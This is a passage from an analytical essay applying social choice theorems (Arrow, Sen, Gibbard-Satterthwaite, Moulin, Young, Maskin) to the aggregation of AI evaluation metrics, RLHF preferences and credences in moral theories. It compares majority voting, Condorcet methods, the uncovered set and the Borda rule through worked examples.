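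Gordienko and colleagues also test two other restrictions. A profile is group-separable if every set of three or more models can be split into two parts so that each metric ranks all of one part above all of the other. The metrics may differ on which part is better. A profile is distance-restricted to degree 1 if any two metrics rank at most one pair of models differently. Majority voting is transitive under either restriction, though in the group-separable case the number of metrics must again be odd.

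They checked 83 sets of models against 42 sets of metrics, or 3,486 combinations. Single-peakedness held in all 57 subjects for 40.9% of these, and at least one of the three restrictions did for 46.5%. Majority voting was transitive far more often than that, in about 94% of the profiles for individual subjects, compared with 67% for random rankings. The choice of metrics made a large difference when there were three of them:

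| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Majority transitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they look, because the accuracy metrics all check whether a model's answer matches the correct one and differ only in how much extra text or variation in format they allow. Whenever two of them agree, they outvote the efficiency metric, so the majority ranking is nearly always the accuracy ranking. The bottom row is a fairer test because its metrics measure three different things, and there majority voting fails to give a consistent ranking about one time in five. The pattern also varies with the data. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public repository for machine learning, only four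 satisfied any of the restrictions, although majority voting still ranked the models consistently on 40.

A restriction on the rankings lets a rule avoid Arrow's impossibility result only if we can count on the restriction before seeing the rankings. If no restriction holds and the majorities cycle, Gordienko and colleagues advise choosing a model that beats every other or, if there is none, drawing up a shortlist of models that each beat every model outside it. This is sensible advice, but a procedure with this fallback accepts every profile, so it can't rely on a restriction to avoid the impossibility. It avoids it instead by sometimes not giving a complete ranking.

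### Applying the theorems to human feedback

Mishra infers from Arrow's theorem that there is no unique voting rule for aligning AI democratically through RLHF, and proposes that developers disclose the rule they use in the model card, the document that describes a model at its release. Disclosure is a good idea, but Mishra confuses two problems that Okasha separated. Kuhn's problem is that several rules are acceptable and there is no neutral way to choose among them, whereas Arrow's is that no rule meets all the conditions.

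Mishra also draws on Amartya Sen's liberal paradox, a theorem about individual rights published in 1970. Sen's condition of minimal liberalism requires that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options that differ only in something private to that person. Sen proved that no rule can satisfy both this condition and the Pareto condition for every profile and always have an option to choose.

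In Sen's example there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd.

| Person | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, nobody reads it |

Prude most wants nobody to read the book, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it. Prude has the right to decide between "Prude" and "nobody", so "nobody" ranks above "Prude". Lewd has the right to decide between "Lewd" and "nobody", so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". But both prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so the Pareto condition ranks "Prude" above "Lewd". This completes a cycle in which every option loses to another. The argument uses neither IIA nor a full ranking of the options. Richer scores don't remove the cycle, because the rights and the Pareto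 condition depend only on the order in which each person ranks the options.

Mishra's version for RLHF has two annotators and three outputs: (1) a political party is fascist, (2) it isn't, and (3) the matter is complicated. As printed, the example contains no contradiction. One annotator ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2 and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1, and the order 2, 3, 1 meets every requirement. A contradiction would arise if the second annotator ranked them 1, 2, 3.

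That slip is easy to repair, but it's harder to say what the rights would be. A statement that a model makes to all its users is hardly private to one annotator, and ordinary RLHF gives no annotator the final say over anything. Minimal liberalism makes more sense for a model that may answer different users differently. Even for such a model, Mishra's conclusion that RLHF can't respect everyone's private preferences goes beyond the theorem, which establishes a conflict between rights and the Pareto condition. In Sen's example, letting Lewd read the book respects both people's rights, though both would have preferred another outcome.

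The paradox is more of a practical danger for a developer who divides authority among reward models. Suppose a safety model ranks three responses Z, X, Y and an accuracy model ranks them X, Y, Z. The safety model decides between X and Z, and the accuracy model decides between Y and Z. Then Z beats X, Y beats Z, and X beats Y because both models rank it higher. Every response loses to another, so letting each model decide within its own field, which sounds reasonable, can leave the developer with no response to choose.

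Dai and Fleisig argue that theorems about elections need adjusting before anyone applies them to RLHF. A reward model has to score unseen responses and also serve people whom the developer never hired. They therefore distinguish between generalising from known preferences to new responses and combining conflicting preferences, and observe that RLHF research has concentrated almost entirely on generalisation.

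The paper restates the voting conditions by treating each prompt together with a response as an option described by a list of features. Each annotator, drawn from some larger population, has a weight for every feature, and the weighted sum gives that person's reward. The paper's version of the Pareto condition requires that if everyone in the population scores one option above another by more than a margin ε, so does the reward model. This includes options and people not in the data, so a developer could violate the condition by having too little data, however good the aggregation rule is.

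Their counterpart of the condition that a Condorcet winner should win changes the criterion as well as the setting. It uses the average difference in reward across the population instead of counting how many people prefer each response. If two people favour one response by 1 point each and a third opposes it by 3, the average is −1/3 and the third person prevails against the majority. This is closer to adding up utilities than to Condorcet's idea, and it requires reward differences that can be compared between people, which choices between pairs of responses don't provide.

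These differences make the theorem harder to apply, but they don't remove the conflict behind it. If a single prompt has five responses and enough annotators to compare every pair many times, there is nothing left to generalise, but the developer still has to decide what to do when the majorities cycle. Dai and Fleisig don't claim to escape the theorem. They warn against reading it as proof that public input can't work, because the conditions that matter depend on the decision. Assuming that rewards are weighted sums of features also restricts the possible profiles, but it can cause other failures when there are too few features.

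Muandet (2022), in *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*, proves a similar theorem about learning algorithms in general. The inputs are environments, which are data sources such as hospitals, phones or demographic groups. The options are the models an algorithm might learn, and each environment scores a model by its average error there. The theorem uses counterparts of the Pareto condition and IIA, plus a third condition, invariance. Muandet shows that with three or more environments, the only algorithms that meet all three conditions are those that minimise the error in a single environment and ignore the rest.

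The impossibility results mainly from the invariance condition, which treats the errors as interval scales that cannot be compared with one another. Sen had already extended Arrow's result to this case. Before invoking the theorem, one should therefore check whether the errors really are incomparable. If five hospitals all report the share of patients whom a model misdiagnoses, a percentage point means the same thing in each, and the developer can average the errors. If one hospital reports misdiagnoses and another reports errors in predicting the length of stay, the theorem is much more relevant. Muandet also identifies incomparability as the main obstacle.

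### Inputs that can misreport

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about honest voting. It applies to rules that pick a single winner from any profile of rankings, when at least three options can win. If no voter can ever get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking, the rule always picks one particular voter's favourite.

Voters in ordinary elections can be tempted to lie about their preferences. Suppose 40% of voters rank the options A, B, C, 35% rank them B, A, C, and 25% rank them C, B, A. If the option with the most first-place votes wins, A wins. But if the last group pretends to like B best, B wins with 60%, which that group prefers to A winning.

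The theorem still holds when the inputs are moral theories, but manipulation is no longer a danger because theories can't misreport. Jason can therefore use a rule that would be easy to manipulate in an election. Manipulation would become a risk if he asked a committee to speak for the theories, since an advocate of virtue theory might exaggerate. A finished reward model doesn't misreport to influence the combined result either, although the annotators who supplied its training data may have answered strategically.

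Whether annotators have a reason to lie depends on who they are. A contractor who labels responses for an hourly wage and never uses the model gains little by lying, but members of the public whom a developer invites to shape a system that affects them could gain a good deal. Dai and Fleisig consider the problem less pressing in RLHF than in elections, because there are so many options and the output is a scoring function instead of a winner. That makes manipulation harder to plan, but a group could still consistently mark down one kind of answer.

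*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that honest rules exist under a strong assumption. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features, and that the model faces many queries, each a choice between two answers. For each query, let α be the difference between the two answers' features and p the probability that the model chooses the first. The model's impact is the average of α(p − ½) over all the queries it will face. A person's welfare is then the dot product of that person's weights and the impact, so the model affects welfare only through its impact.

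A rule can therefore settle each query by a separate vote that counts only which answer each person prefers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that no one can gain by misreporting under such a rule, as long as an extra vote for an answer never reduces its chances. Exaggerating how much one cares changes nothing, and voting for the answer one likes less can only make that answer more likely. One example is random dictatorship, which draws a person at random and follows that person's preferences. The result doesn't contradict the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, because it allows the outcome to be a mixture and restricts people's preferences to those that fit the weighted-sum form.

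Pooled RLHF is close to these rules. If the training queries resemble those the model will face and the annotators answer without error, the trained model has the same overall impact as one that settles each query by a vote, with each annotator weighted by their share of the answers to that query. Under those assumptions, annotators have no reason to lie. The model's answer to a particular query may still differ from the vote, and because real annotators make mistakes, the guarantee holds only approximately.

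Encouraging honest reporting can also reduce total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total. The worst cases arise when a few people care intensely about something that a large majority mildly opposes, because the rule guards against exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel. The loss was limited in their four datasets, which cover kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses, and which contained no such cases.

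## Rules that follow one theory or count pairwise majorities

Jason could respond to Arrow's theorem by accepting a dictator. Under the rule My Favourite Theory, a decision-maker follows the theory they have the most credence in, so Jason would follow consequentialism and hire C.

The bare rule handles ties badly. If consequentialism ranked two applicants equally and both other theories preferred the first, Jason would have to rank them equally. The natural repair is to pass such a pair to the next most credible theory, and so on down the list, with a fixed order for theories that have the same credence. The repaired rule always produces a complete and transitive ranking. It meets the Pareto condition because the favourite theory shares any preference that all the theories hold. It meets IIA because its ranking of two applicants depends only on how each theory ranks those two. The only one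 of Arrow's conditions it violates is non-dictatorship.

Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, think this drawback is worth accepting because the rule leads to consistent choices over time and never requires comparing one theory's scores with another's. They argue that its main rivals either need such comparisons or are vulnerable to a moral version of the money pump, a series of trades that each look like an improvement but together leave the trader worse off.

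### Where one theory ends and another begins

Suppose Alice has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rights-based theory. Under My Favourite Theory, she should follow utilitarianism. But one version of utilitarianism counts pleasure and another counts satisfied preferences, and Alice finds them equally plausible. If she lists them separately, each has 30%, and under the same rule she should follow the rights-based theory instead. Her moral beliefs have not changed, and both versions of utilitarianism may have the same implications for the act in question.

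Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, calls this the most common objection to the rule and restates his and Torpman's answer. Alice should treat two theories as versions of one theory if and only if she is certain that she will never face a choice where they prescribe different options. An option can give more pleasure but satisfy fewer preferences, so Alice has three theories and should follow the rights-based one. This test makes the count of theories less arbitrary, but it divides them very finely.

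MacAskill exploits this in his rejoinder, which concerns someone who is almost certain of prioritarianism but unsure how much extra weight to give the worse off. For example, she might have 1% credence in each of 97 versions of prioritarianism and 3% in utilitarianism. The versions count as separate theories because they would disagree in some future choice. In her current choice, however, all 97 recommend one act and utilitarianism recommends another. Under My Favourite Theory, she should follow utilitarianism, although she is 97% confident that it is false.

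Gustafsson replies that this example is persuasive only if we assume either that a person should do whatever is most likely to be right or that the versions of prioritarianism belong together. The first assumption is a different rule with its own faults. If the second is true, there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. He adds that a bias against theories with an arbitrary element, such as the exact weight given to the worse off, may be justified because arbitrariness is a defect in a theory.

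Even with this reply, My Favourite Theory still needs a better way of grouping theories, and nobody has supplied one. The remark about arbitrariness also seems to count the same defect twice, since someone who dislikes arbitrary weights should already have lowered her credence in prioritarianism. Rules that add up the credence behind each act, or behind each comparison between two acts, don't have this grouping problem, because splitting a theory into versions that agree about the options at hand leaves those totals unchanged.

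### Counting first places

My Favourite Option is the simplest rule of that kind. It adds up the credence of the theories that rank each option first, then selects the option with the highest total, which is the one most likely to be right. Voting theorists call this method plurality voting.

My Favourite Option needs so little information that it can handle even theories that only sort acts into permissible and impermissible. Tarsney's *Vive la Différence?* describes one such theory, an extreme libertarian view on which morality consists entirely of prohibitions. But the rule ignores any further information a theory provides, including how far an option falls short of the best one.

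MacAskill and colleagues test both rules on the case of Julia, a judge who is very confident that the defendant, Smith, is innocent of murder. A crowd outside wants a conviction and will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. If she calls for a retrial, a later court will acquit him, and a riot then is much less likely. Her options are to convict (A), to call for a retrial (B) or to acquit (C).

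| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| A variant of utilitarianism | 35% | A, B, C |
| A variant of common-sense morality | 34% | B, C, A |
| A deontological theory | 31% | C, B, A |

Both rules require Julia to convict a man she believes innocent, because utilitarianism is her favourite theory and conviction is the option most likely to be right. Yet she has 65% credence that convicting him is the worst of the three options, and she is certain that a retrial is at least second best. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that both rules ignore relevant information about how the theories rank options below first place.

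This seems right. It is enough for the argument that Julia has 65% credence that a retrial is better than a conviction and 69% credence that it is better than an acquittal. The argument doesn't depend on second place being nearly as good as first, which no ordinal theory could establish.

My Favourite Option also violates IIA. Suppose the deontological theory ranked Julia's options B, C, A instead of C, B, A. Every theory would still order A and B as before, but B would now have 65% of the first places and overtake A.

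If the rule is used to rank all the options by the total credence of the theories that put each one first, it violates the Pareto condition too. Suppose all three theories ranked the options A, B, C. Then B and C would tie at zero, even though every theory ranks B above C. The rule avoids this problem when it is only used to pick a winner, because an option that every theory ranks below some other option gets no first-place credence and so cannot win.

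Between two options, My Favourite Option is majority voting. If Jason considered the applicants two at a time, he would choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and someone could charge him a small fee for each swap until he had his original choice again. Gustafsson and Torpman regard this as a serious fault. Gustafsson reports that MacAskill and colleagues doubt the force of such arguments because a person might regulate her own choices to avoid the loss, but he thinks this reply fails.

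### Gustafsson's second thoughts

By 2022 Gustafsson had turned against My Favourite Theory as well. He imagines someone with 50% credence in each of two theories who is about to read a paper with a strong new argument. She doesn't know which theory it favours, but she expects it to raise her credence in that theory, to 60% in this version of the example. She will then face one of two choices, depending on which theory the argument favours. The scores are on each theory's own scale.

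| The argument favours | Act | Score on theory 1 | Score on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | Bold | 5 | 1 |
| Theory 1 | Cautious | 4 | 4 |
| Theory 2 | Bold | 1 | 5 |
| Theory 2 | Cautious | 4 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory recommends the bold act in both cases, because the newly favoured theory gives it 5 and the cautious act only 4. If theory 1 is true, the chance that the argument favours it is 60%, so always acting boldly has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always acting cautiously scores 4. The same calculation holds if theory 2 is true. She therefore knows in advance that the rule commits her to a plan with a lower expected score than always acting cautiously, whichever theory is true. In general, if the argument shifts her credence by ε, the bold plan has an expected score of 3 + 4ε, which is less than 4 whenever ε is below 1/4.

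She could avoid this by choosing a plan before reading the paper and sticking to it, since neither theory recommends being bold in both cases. But she would then have to ignore the new moral evidence when she acted. The stakes in this example also depend on what the paper argues, which may seem odd, but Gustafsson gives a more complicated example without that feature.

The argument doesn't favour any other rule that uses only rankings. With two acts and two theories, My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and majority voting all follow the more credible theory, so all of them recommend the bold plan. The argument also requires theories that measure differences, because a theory that only ranks acts gives no expected scores. It mainly shows that these rules can give poor results when the theories contain more information than a ranking.

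### Comparing options two at a time

Condorcet methods use more of each ranking. They compare the options two at a time by adding up credence, as Jason did. Any method belongs to this family if it chooses the Condorcet winner, an option that beats all the others, whenever one exists. In Julia's case, a retrial is the Condorcet winner because it beats both alternatives.

When the majorities form a cycle, the methods differ. The Simpson–Kramer method ranks the options by their biggest defeat, from smallest to largest. The size of a defeat is the credence against the option minus the credence for it. In Jason's cycle each applicant loses once, A and B by 40 points and C by only 20, so C comes first and the other two tie. MacAskill and colleagues also think C is the right choice.

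The Simpson–Kramer method works less well for ranking the remaining options. If Jason were certain that the right order was A, B, C, then B and C would tie because each would lose to A by 100 points, and this tie violates the Pareto condition. Ranked Pairs avoids this. It accepts the widest majorities first and rejects any that would complete a cycle. Unanimous preferences can't form a cycle, so it always keeps them. But it also gives a complete ranking for every profile, and no theory dictates that ranking at Jason's credences, so by Arrow's theorem it must violate IIA.

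Many voting theorists would accept that, and MacAskill and colleagues call Condorcet methods the gold standard of voting theory. These methods appeal partly because they leave voters few opportunities to gain by lying, but that advantage is irrelevant to moral theories, which can't misreport. MacAskill and colleagues reject Condorcet methods because of how these methods respond to changes in credence.

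### When more credence makes things worse

They rely on a condition called Updating Consistency. Suppose a theory and the overall ranking both put x above y. If the decision-maker then raises her credence in that theory and lowers her credence in all the others proportionally, the overall ranking must still put x above y. In *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill gives this condition as his key reason for preferring the Borda rule to other voting systems.

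In his example, which the book also uses, a military commander named Jane has to take aid to a distant town through enemy territory. There are 100 soldiers on each side, and she has four options.

| Option | Enemy non-soldiers killed | Own soldiers surviving | Enemy soldiers surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: bomb a hospital as a distraction | 10 civilians | 100 | 100 |
| B: bomb an ammunition factory | 10 engineers | 90 | 90 |
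| C: go in moderately armed | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| D: go in heavily armed | 0 | 95 | 0 |

Jane divides her credence, measured here in sixteenths, among five theories.

| Theory | Credence | What matters | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Utilitarianism | 5 | The fewest deaths | A, B, C, D |
| 2. Partialist consequentialism | 3 | The fewest deaths, ignoring enemy soldiers | D, A, B, C |
| 3. Mild non-consequentialism | 3 | As in theory 2, but killing as a means is slightly worse than letting someone die in battle | D, A, C, B |
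| 4. Moderate non-consequentialism | 4 | The fewest deaths, but no killing of civilians as a means | B, C, D, A |
| 5. Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | 1 | The fewest deaths, but no killing of civilians or engineers as a means; killing civilians is much worse | C, D, B, A |

Jane then hears new arguments for theory 5, and her credence in it rises from 1 part in 16 to 5 parts in 20. The other theories keep their 5, 3, 3 and 4 parts, so her credences in them fall proportionally. The table shows the winner of each comparison and the parts on each side.

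| Comparison | Before (16 parts) | After (20 parts) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, 11 to 5 | A, 11 to 9 |
| A and C | A, 11 to 5 | A, 11 to 9 |
| A and D | D, 11 to 5 | D, 15 to 5 |
| B and C | B, 12 to 4 | B, 12 to 8 |
| B and D | B, 9 to 7 | D, 11 to 9 |
| C and D | C, 10 to 6 | C, 14 to 6 |

Before the change, the biggest defeats are 6 parts for A, 6 for B, 8 for C and 4 for D, so the Simpson–Kramer method chooses D. Afterwards they are 10 for A, 2 for B, 4 for C and 8 for D, and the method chooses B. (The book's footnotes have C losing to B by 5 parts instead of 4, and give D's 8-part defeat to B instead of C. Neither slip affects the winner.)

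Jane has become more confident in theory 5, which ranks D above B, and as a result the method now chooses B instead of D. B beat D in their direct comparison before, and D beats B now. That comparison does not affect the method's choice because it is not D's biggest defeat in either case. The choice changes because theory 5 also ranks C above D, which doubles D's biggest defeat, and B above A, which shrinks B's biggest defeat. Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method, another well-known Condorcet method, also switch from D to B.

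The economist Hervé Moulin proved in *Condorcet's Principle Implies the No Show Paradox* (1988) that under any Condorcet method with at least four candidates, a voter can do better by staying at home than by voting honestly. Applied to credences, this means that every Condorcet method violates Updating Consistency. MacAskill and colleagues omit the proof because they consider it too complex, but Jane's theories provide a short one.

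Under any Condorcet method that always names a single winner and satisfies Updating Consistency, an option x can't win if some option y beats it by more than anything beats y. Suppose x did win. We can then add parts to a theory that ranks x first and y second, more than y's biggest defeat but fewer than the margin by which y beats x. Now y beats every other option, including x, so the method must choose y. But this contradicts Updating Consistency, which doesn't let the method put y above x when the theory that gained credence ranks x above y.

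Now apply this test to Jane, starting with no credence in theory 5.

| Option | Theory 5 has 0 of 15 parts | Theory 5 has 5 of 20 parts |
|---|---|---|
| A | Out: loses to D by 5, and D's biggest defeat is 3 | Out: loses to D by 10, and D's biggest defeat is 8 |
| B | Out: loses to A by 7, and A's biggest defeat is 5 | Wins |
| C | Out: loses to B by 9, and B's biggest defeat is 7 | Out: loses to B by 4, and B's biggest defeat is 2 |
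| D | Wins | Out: loses to C by 8, and C's biggest defeat is 4 |

The method therefore has to choose D at first and B later, although the only theory that gained credence ranks D above B. So no such method satisfies Updating Consistency. (A very small initial credence in theory 5 gives the same result.)

*Condorcet's principle and the strong no-show paradoxes* (2014) shows that under every Condorcet rule, adding a ballot that ranks a candidate first can cause that candidate to lose. The result applies to elections with at least four candidates in which voters may rank some of them equally.

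In an election, the paradox gives some people a reason not to vote, but this objection doesn't carry over to moral theories, which don't choose whether to take part. An objection from MacAskill and colleagues does apply. They argue that when theories only rank options, nothing should matter except how highly each theory ranks an option and how much credence the theory has. It would then be perverse for a theory's preferred option to do worse because the theory had become more credible. A defender of Condorcet methods could answer that theory 5 also ranks C above D, so new evidence for it is partly evidence against D. That explains how the reversal happens, but it hardly justifies moving Jane to B, which theory 5 ranks below D.

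Updating Consistency is thus a strong reason to avoid these methods when credences are likely to change, but the Borda rule isn't the only alternative that satisfies it. My Favourite Option and My Favourite Theory do too. Under My Favourite Theory, a theory that gains credence either becomes the favourite, in which case its own ranking prevails, or leaves the old favourite in place. The case against those two rules has to rest on examples like Julia's.

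### The uncovered set

Tarsney, who thinks that the Borda rule reads sizes of difference into theories that only rank, prefers a Condorcet method that can return several options. It is the uncovered set, in a version due to the political scientist Richard McKelvey. One option covers another if it meets three requirements:

- it beats the other option;
- it beats everything that the other option beats;
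- everything that beats it also beats the other option.

The uncovered set consists of all the options that no option covers.

In Julia's case, a retrial beats both alternatives and so covers them, leaving it as the only choice. In Jason's case, A beats B, but B beats C and A does not, so A doesn't cover B. The same reasoning applies to the other pairs in the cycle, so the uncovered set contains all three applicants and the rule doesn't help Jason choose whom to hire. His extra credence in consequentialism doesn't change this, because the uncovered set depends only on which option wins each comparison, not on the margin.

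However, ignoring margins helps with Updating Consistency. Tarsney claims that the uncovered set mostly avoids MacAskill's objection to Condorcet methods, and Jane's case supports this claim. Before she hears the new arguments, B covers C, and the uncovered set is A, B and D. Afterwards, A covers B, and the set is A, C and D. The theory that gained credence ranks the options C, D, B, A, so its first choice, C, has replaced its third, B.

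More generally, when there are no ties, the uncovered set has a single member only if that member is a Condorcet winner. Suppose D is the Condorcet winner and Jane becomes more confident in a theory that ranks D above B. D still beats B, so B can't become the Condorcet winner. Under the uncovered set, unlike the Simpson–Kramer method, greater confidence in a theory therefore never replaces one sole winner with another that the theory ranks lower.

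Adding support for a theory can still eliminate the option it ranks first. Suppose Jason keeps his three theories at 30, 30 and 40 parts and gives 30 further parts to a new theory that ranks the applicants A, C, B. C now beats both A and B by 70 to 60, so the uncovered set shrinks from all three applicants to C alone. A is eliminated even though the new theory ranks it first. This doesn't strictly violate Updating Consistency, because A was never ahead of C. *The strong no show paradoxes are a common flaw in Condorcet voting correspondences* (Pérez, 2001) addresses such failures in Condorcet methods that return a set of winners.

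The uncovered set doesn't provide the complete ranking that Arrow required. It also violates IIA, because whether one option covers another depends on how both compare with third options. It does satisfy the Pareto condition, because if every theory ranks one option above another, the first covers the second.

The theories may support no more than a shortlist, but Jason can hire only one person. If he uses a fixed rule to pick one person from it, such as taking the one with the smallest defeat, he again has a Condorcet method with a single winner, and Moulin's theorem applies whenever there are four or more options.

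## The Borda rule, which gives up independence

The Borda rule gives Jason a complete ranking of the applicants and takes each theory's whole ranking into account. Under any one theory, an option's Borda score is the number of options the theory ranks below it minus the number it ranks above it. Jason multiplies each of an option's scores by his credence in the corresponding theory and adds the results to get its credence-weighted Borda score. The rule ranks the options by this score. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the method for elections in 1781.

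If no theory has ties, counting only the options below gives the same order with simpler numbers:

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue theory (A, B, C) | 30 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-consequentialism (B, C, A) | 30 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Consequentialism (C, A, B) | 40 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted total | | 100 | 90 | 110 |

The order is C, A, B, so Jason should hire C, which is also the answer that MacAskill and colleagues find intuitively right. (A footnote in their book misprints the order as A, B, C.)

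The subtraction matters when a theory has ties. If a theory ranks A first and ties B with C, the numbers of options below each option add up to 2, compared with 3 for a theory without ties. With the subtraction, every theory's scores add up to zero, so a theory doesn't lose influence by having ties.

Jason can also calculate these scores from the pairwise comparisons. C beats A by 40 points and loses to B by 20, so its full score is 20. A's is 0 and B's is −20. The Simpson–Kramer method uses only an option's biggest defeat, while the Borda rule adds the margins of all its victories and subtracts the margins of all its defeats. Under the Borda rule, an option that narrowly beats every rival can finish behind one that loses to it narrowly and beats the rest by wide margins.

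### When an applicant withdraws

Suppose A takes another job. Virtue theory and non-consequentialism both rank B above C, so B now beats C by 60 to 40. Jason should therefore hire B, although he should have hired C while A was available. The Borda rule violates contraction consistency, because removing an applicant he wasn't going to hire changes whom he should hire.

The Borda rule also violates IIA. Showing this requires keeping all three applicants and changing a ranking. Suppose consequentialism ranked them C, B, A instead of C, A, B. The totals would be 60 for A, 130 for B and 110 for C. B would overtake C, even though every theory still orders the two as it did before.

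A rule can satisfy IIA but violate contraction consistency, or the reverse. Suppose a rule follows virtue theory when there are three applicants and consequentialism when there are two. It satisfies IIA for each set of applicants because it follows a single theory there, but it violates contraction consistency because it picks A from all three and switches to C if B withdraws. What MacAskill and colleagues call a broad version of the Borda rule satisfies contraction consistency but violates IIA. It scores each option against every conceivable option and picks the highest scorer among those available. A withdrawal changes none of these scores, so contraction consistency holds. IIA fails because the scores of B and C depend on where each theory ranks everything else.

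MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow version, which counts only the available options, mainly because nobody could work out how an act ranks among all conceivable acts. They also think the usual reasons for wanting contraction consistency are weak here. One reason is that violating it invites tactical voting, but theories can't vote tactically. The other is that violating it exposes people to money pumps. The Borda rule is as vulnerable to these as My Favourite Option, because both amount to majority voting when there are only two options. In reply, they cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed's argument that people with cyclical preferences need not be open to exploitation.

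A harder problem for the narrow version is that Jason loses no information when A withdraws. If consequentialism's ranking of A between B and C is relevant to the choice between those two, it should still be relevant after A has taken another job. A defender of the rule who treats third options as evidence has no obvious reason to ignore that evidence once A withdraws. MacAskill and colleagues concede that someone could reasonably find the violation serious enough to adopt the broad version despite its difficulties.

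### The case for Borda

In the case of Julia, the judge facing a mob, the Borda totals are 134 for a retrial, 96 for an acquittal and 70 for a conviction. The rule therefore picks a retrial, which avoids the result that counted against My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option.

It also satisfies Updating Consistency. One option's lead over another is a sum with one term per theory: the credence in the theory times the number of places by which it ranks the first option above the second. Suppose x leads y and Jane gains credence in a theory that ranks x above y. The proportional cut in her other credences shrinks the old lead without reversing it, and the new credence adds to it, so x stays ahead. In her decision about the aid convoy, where theory 5 ranks the options C, D, B, A and its share rises from 1 part in 16 to 5 parts in 20, the totals are:

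| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 27 | 26 | 19 | 24 |
| After | 27 | 30 | 31 | 32 |

The winner changes from A, which theory 5 ranks last, to D, which it ranks second. (For the second row, the book's footnote gives theory 5 a weight of 4 where it should be 5. That makes the totals 27, 29, 28 and 30 and wrongly puts B above C.)

The argument works for any scoring rule, meaning any rule that gives fixed points for each place in a ranking and adds them up. My Favourite Option is such a rule, with one point for first place and none for the others. To single out the Borda rule, MacAskill and colleagues use a theorem that H. P. Young proved in 1974. It uses a condition called Cancellation, under which all the options tie if, for every pair, the decision-maker has as much credence that the first is better as that the second is. The Borda rule is the only scoring rule that satisfies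 this condition.

This is easy to check with three options. Let first place earn 1 point, second place s points and last place 0. Suppose Jason has 50% credence in the ranking A, B, C and 50% in C, B, A. His credence is evenly split on every pair, so Cancellation requires a three-way tie. A and C each average half a point and B gets s, so s must be one half. The steps between places are then equal, which defines the Borda rule.

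One reason to use a scoring rule is that it satisfies consistency, the central condition in Young's theorem. Consistency requires that if two separate electorates would each choose x, the combined electorate chooses x as well. Nehring (2023), in *Impartial Ordinalism*, identifies this with the sure-thing principle from decision theory, a reading that suits credences well. Suppose Jason is about to hear an argument that will shift his credences, and his present credences are an average of the two sets of credences he might end up with. If he should hire C whichever way the argument turns out, it would be strange to say that he should hire someone else now.

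Cancellation is easier to doubt. In the example where one theory ranks the options A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, someone might prefer B because neither theory ranks it last. MacAskill and colleagues describe this as the ordinal counterpart of risk aversion. They reply that since we should be neutral about risk when we can maximise expected choiceworthiness, we should be neutral here too. But risk neutrality means averaging quantities, and the reply treats B as lying halfway between best and worst, whereas a theory that only ranks options doesn't specify where B lies between the other two.

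### A weaker independence condition

The economist Eric Maskin defends the rule by attacking IIA itself. In Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, he argues that the main reason for IIA is to prevent spoilers. His example draws on the 2016 Republican primaries in the United States:

| Share of voters | Ranking, best first |
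|---|---|
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio, Kasich, Trump |
| 35% | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |

Trump wins because he has the most first places, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. If the 25% who rank Rubio first moved him to last, Kasich would have 60% of the first places and win. IIA rules out such reversals, because no voter has changed how they rank Kasich against Trump. It also rules out using third options to judge how strongly a voter prefers one option to another.

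Maskin therefore proposes a modified IIA. The order of x and y may depend only on how each voter orders them and on how many other options each voter places between them. This still prevents the reversal between Trump and Kasich, since all three groups rank the two next to each other before and after the change. It permits the reversal in Jason's case, where A was at first between C and B in consequentialism's ranking and then wasn't.

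If we know nothing that distinguishes the options, the number of options a voter ranks between two others is evidence of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. Suppose there are three levels of utility, and every assignment of them to x, y and z is equally likely. If a voter ranks z between x and y, then x and y occupy the highest and lowest levels. If the voter ranks z above or below both, x and y occupy neighbouring levels, which are closer together. So on average the gap between x and y is larger when z lies between them.

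Maskin's theorem says that the Borda rule is the only continuous rule that gives a result for every profile of strict rankings and meets modified IIA and four further conditions:

- anonymity, so that only the share of voters behind each ranking matters;
- neutrality in the weak sense, so that the names of the options don't matter;
- positive responsiveness, so that if x and y tie and some voters move x from below y to above it, x comes out ahead;
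- ranking consistency, so that if several separate groups each produce the same strict ranking, its top option is also on top for all of them together.

To prove this for the three rankings in Jason's case, suppose first that his credence is one third in each theory. The rankings then relate A to B, B to C, and C to A in the same way, so a rule that put A above B would also have to put B above C and C above A, which is a cycle. Putting B above A also leads to a cycle, so A and B must tie.

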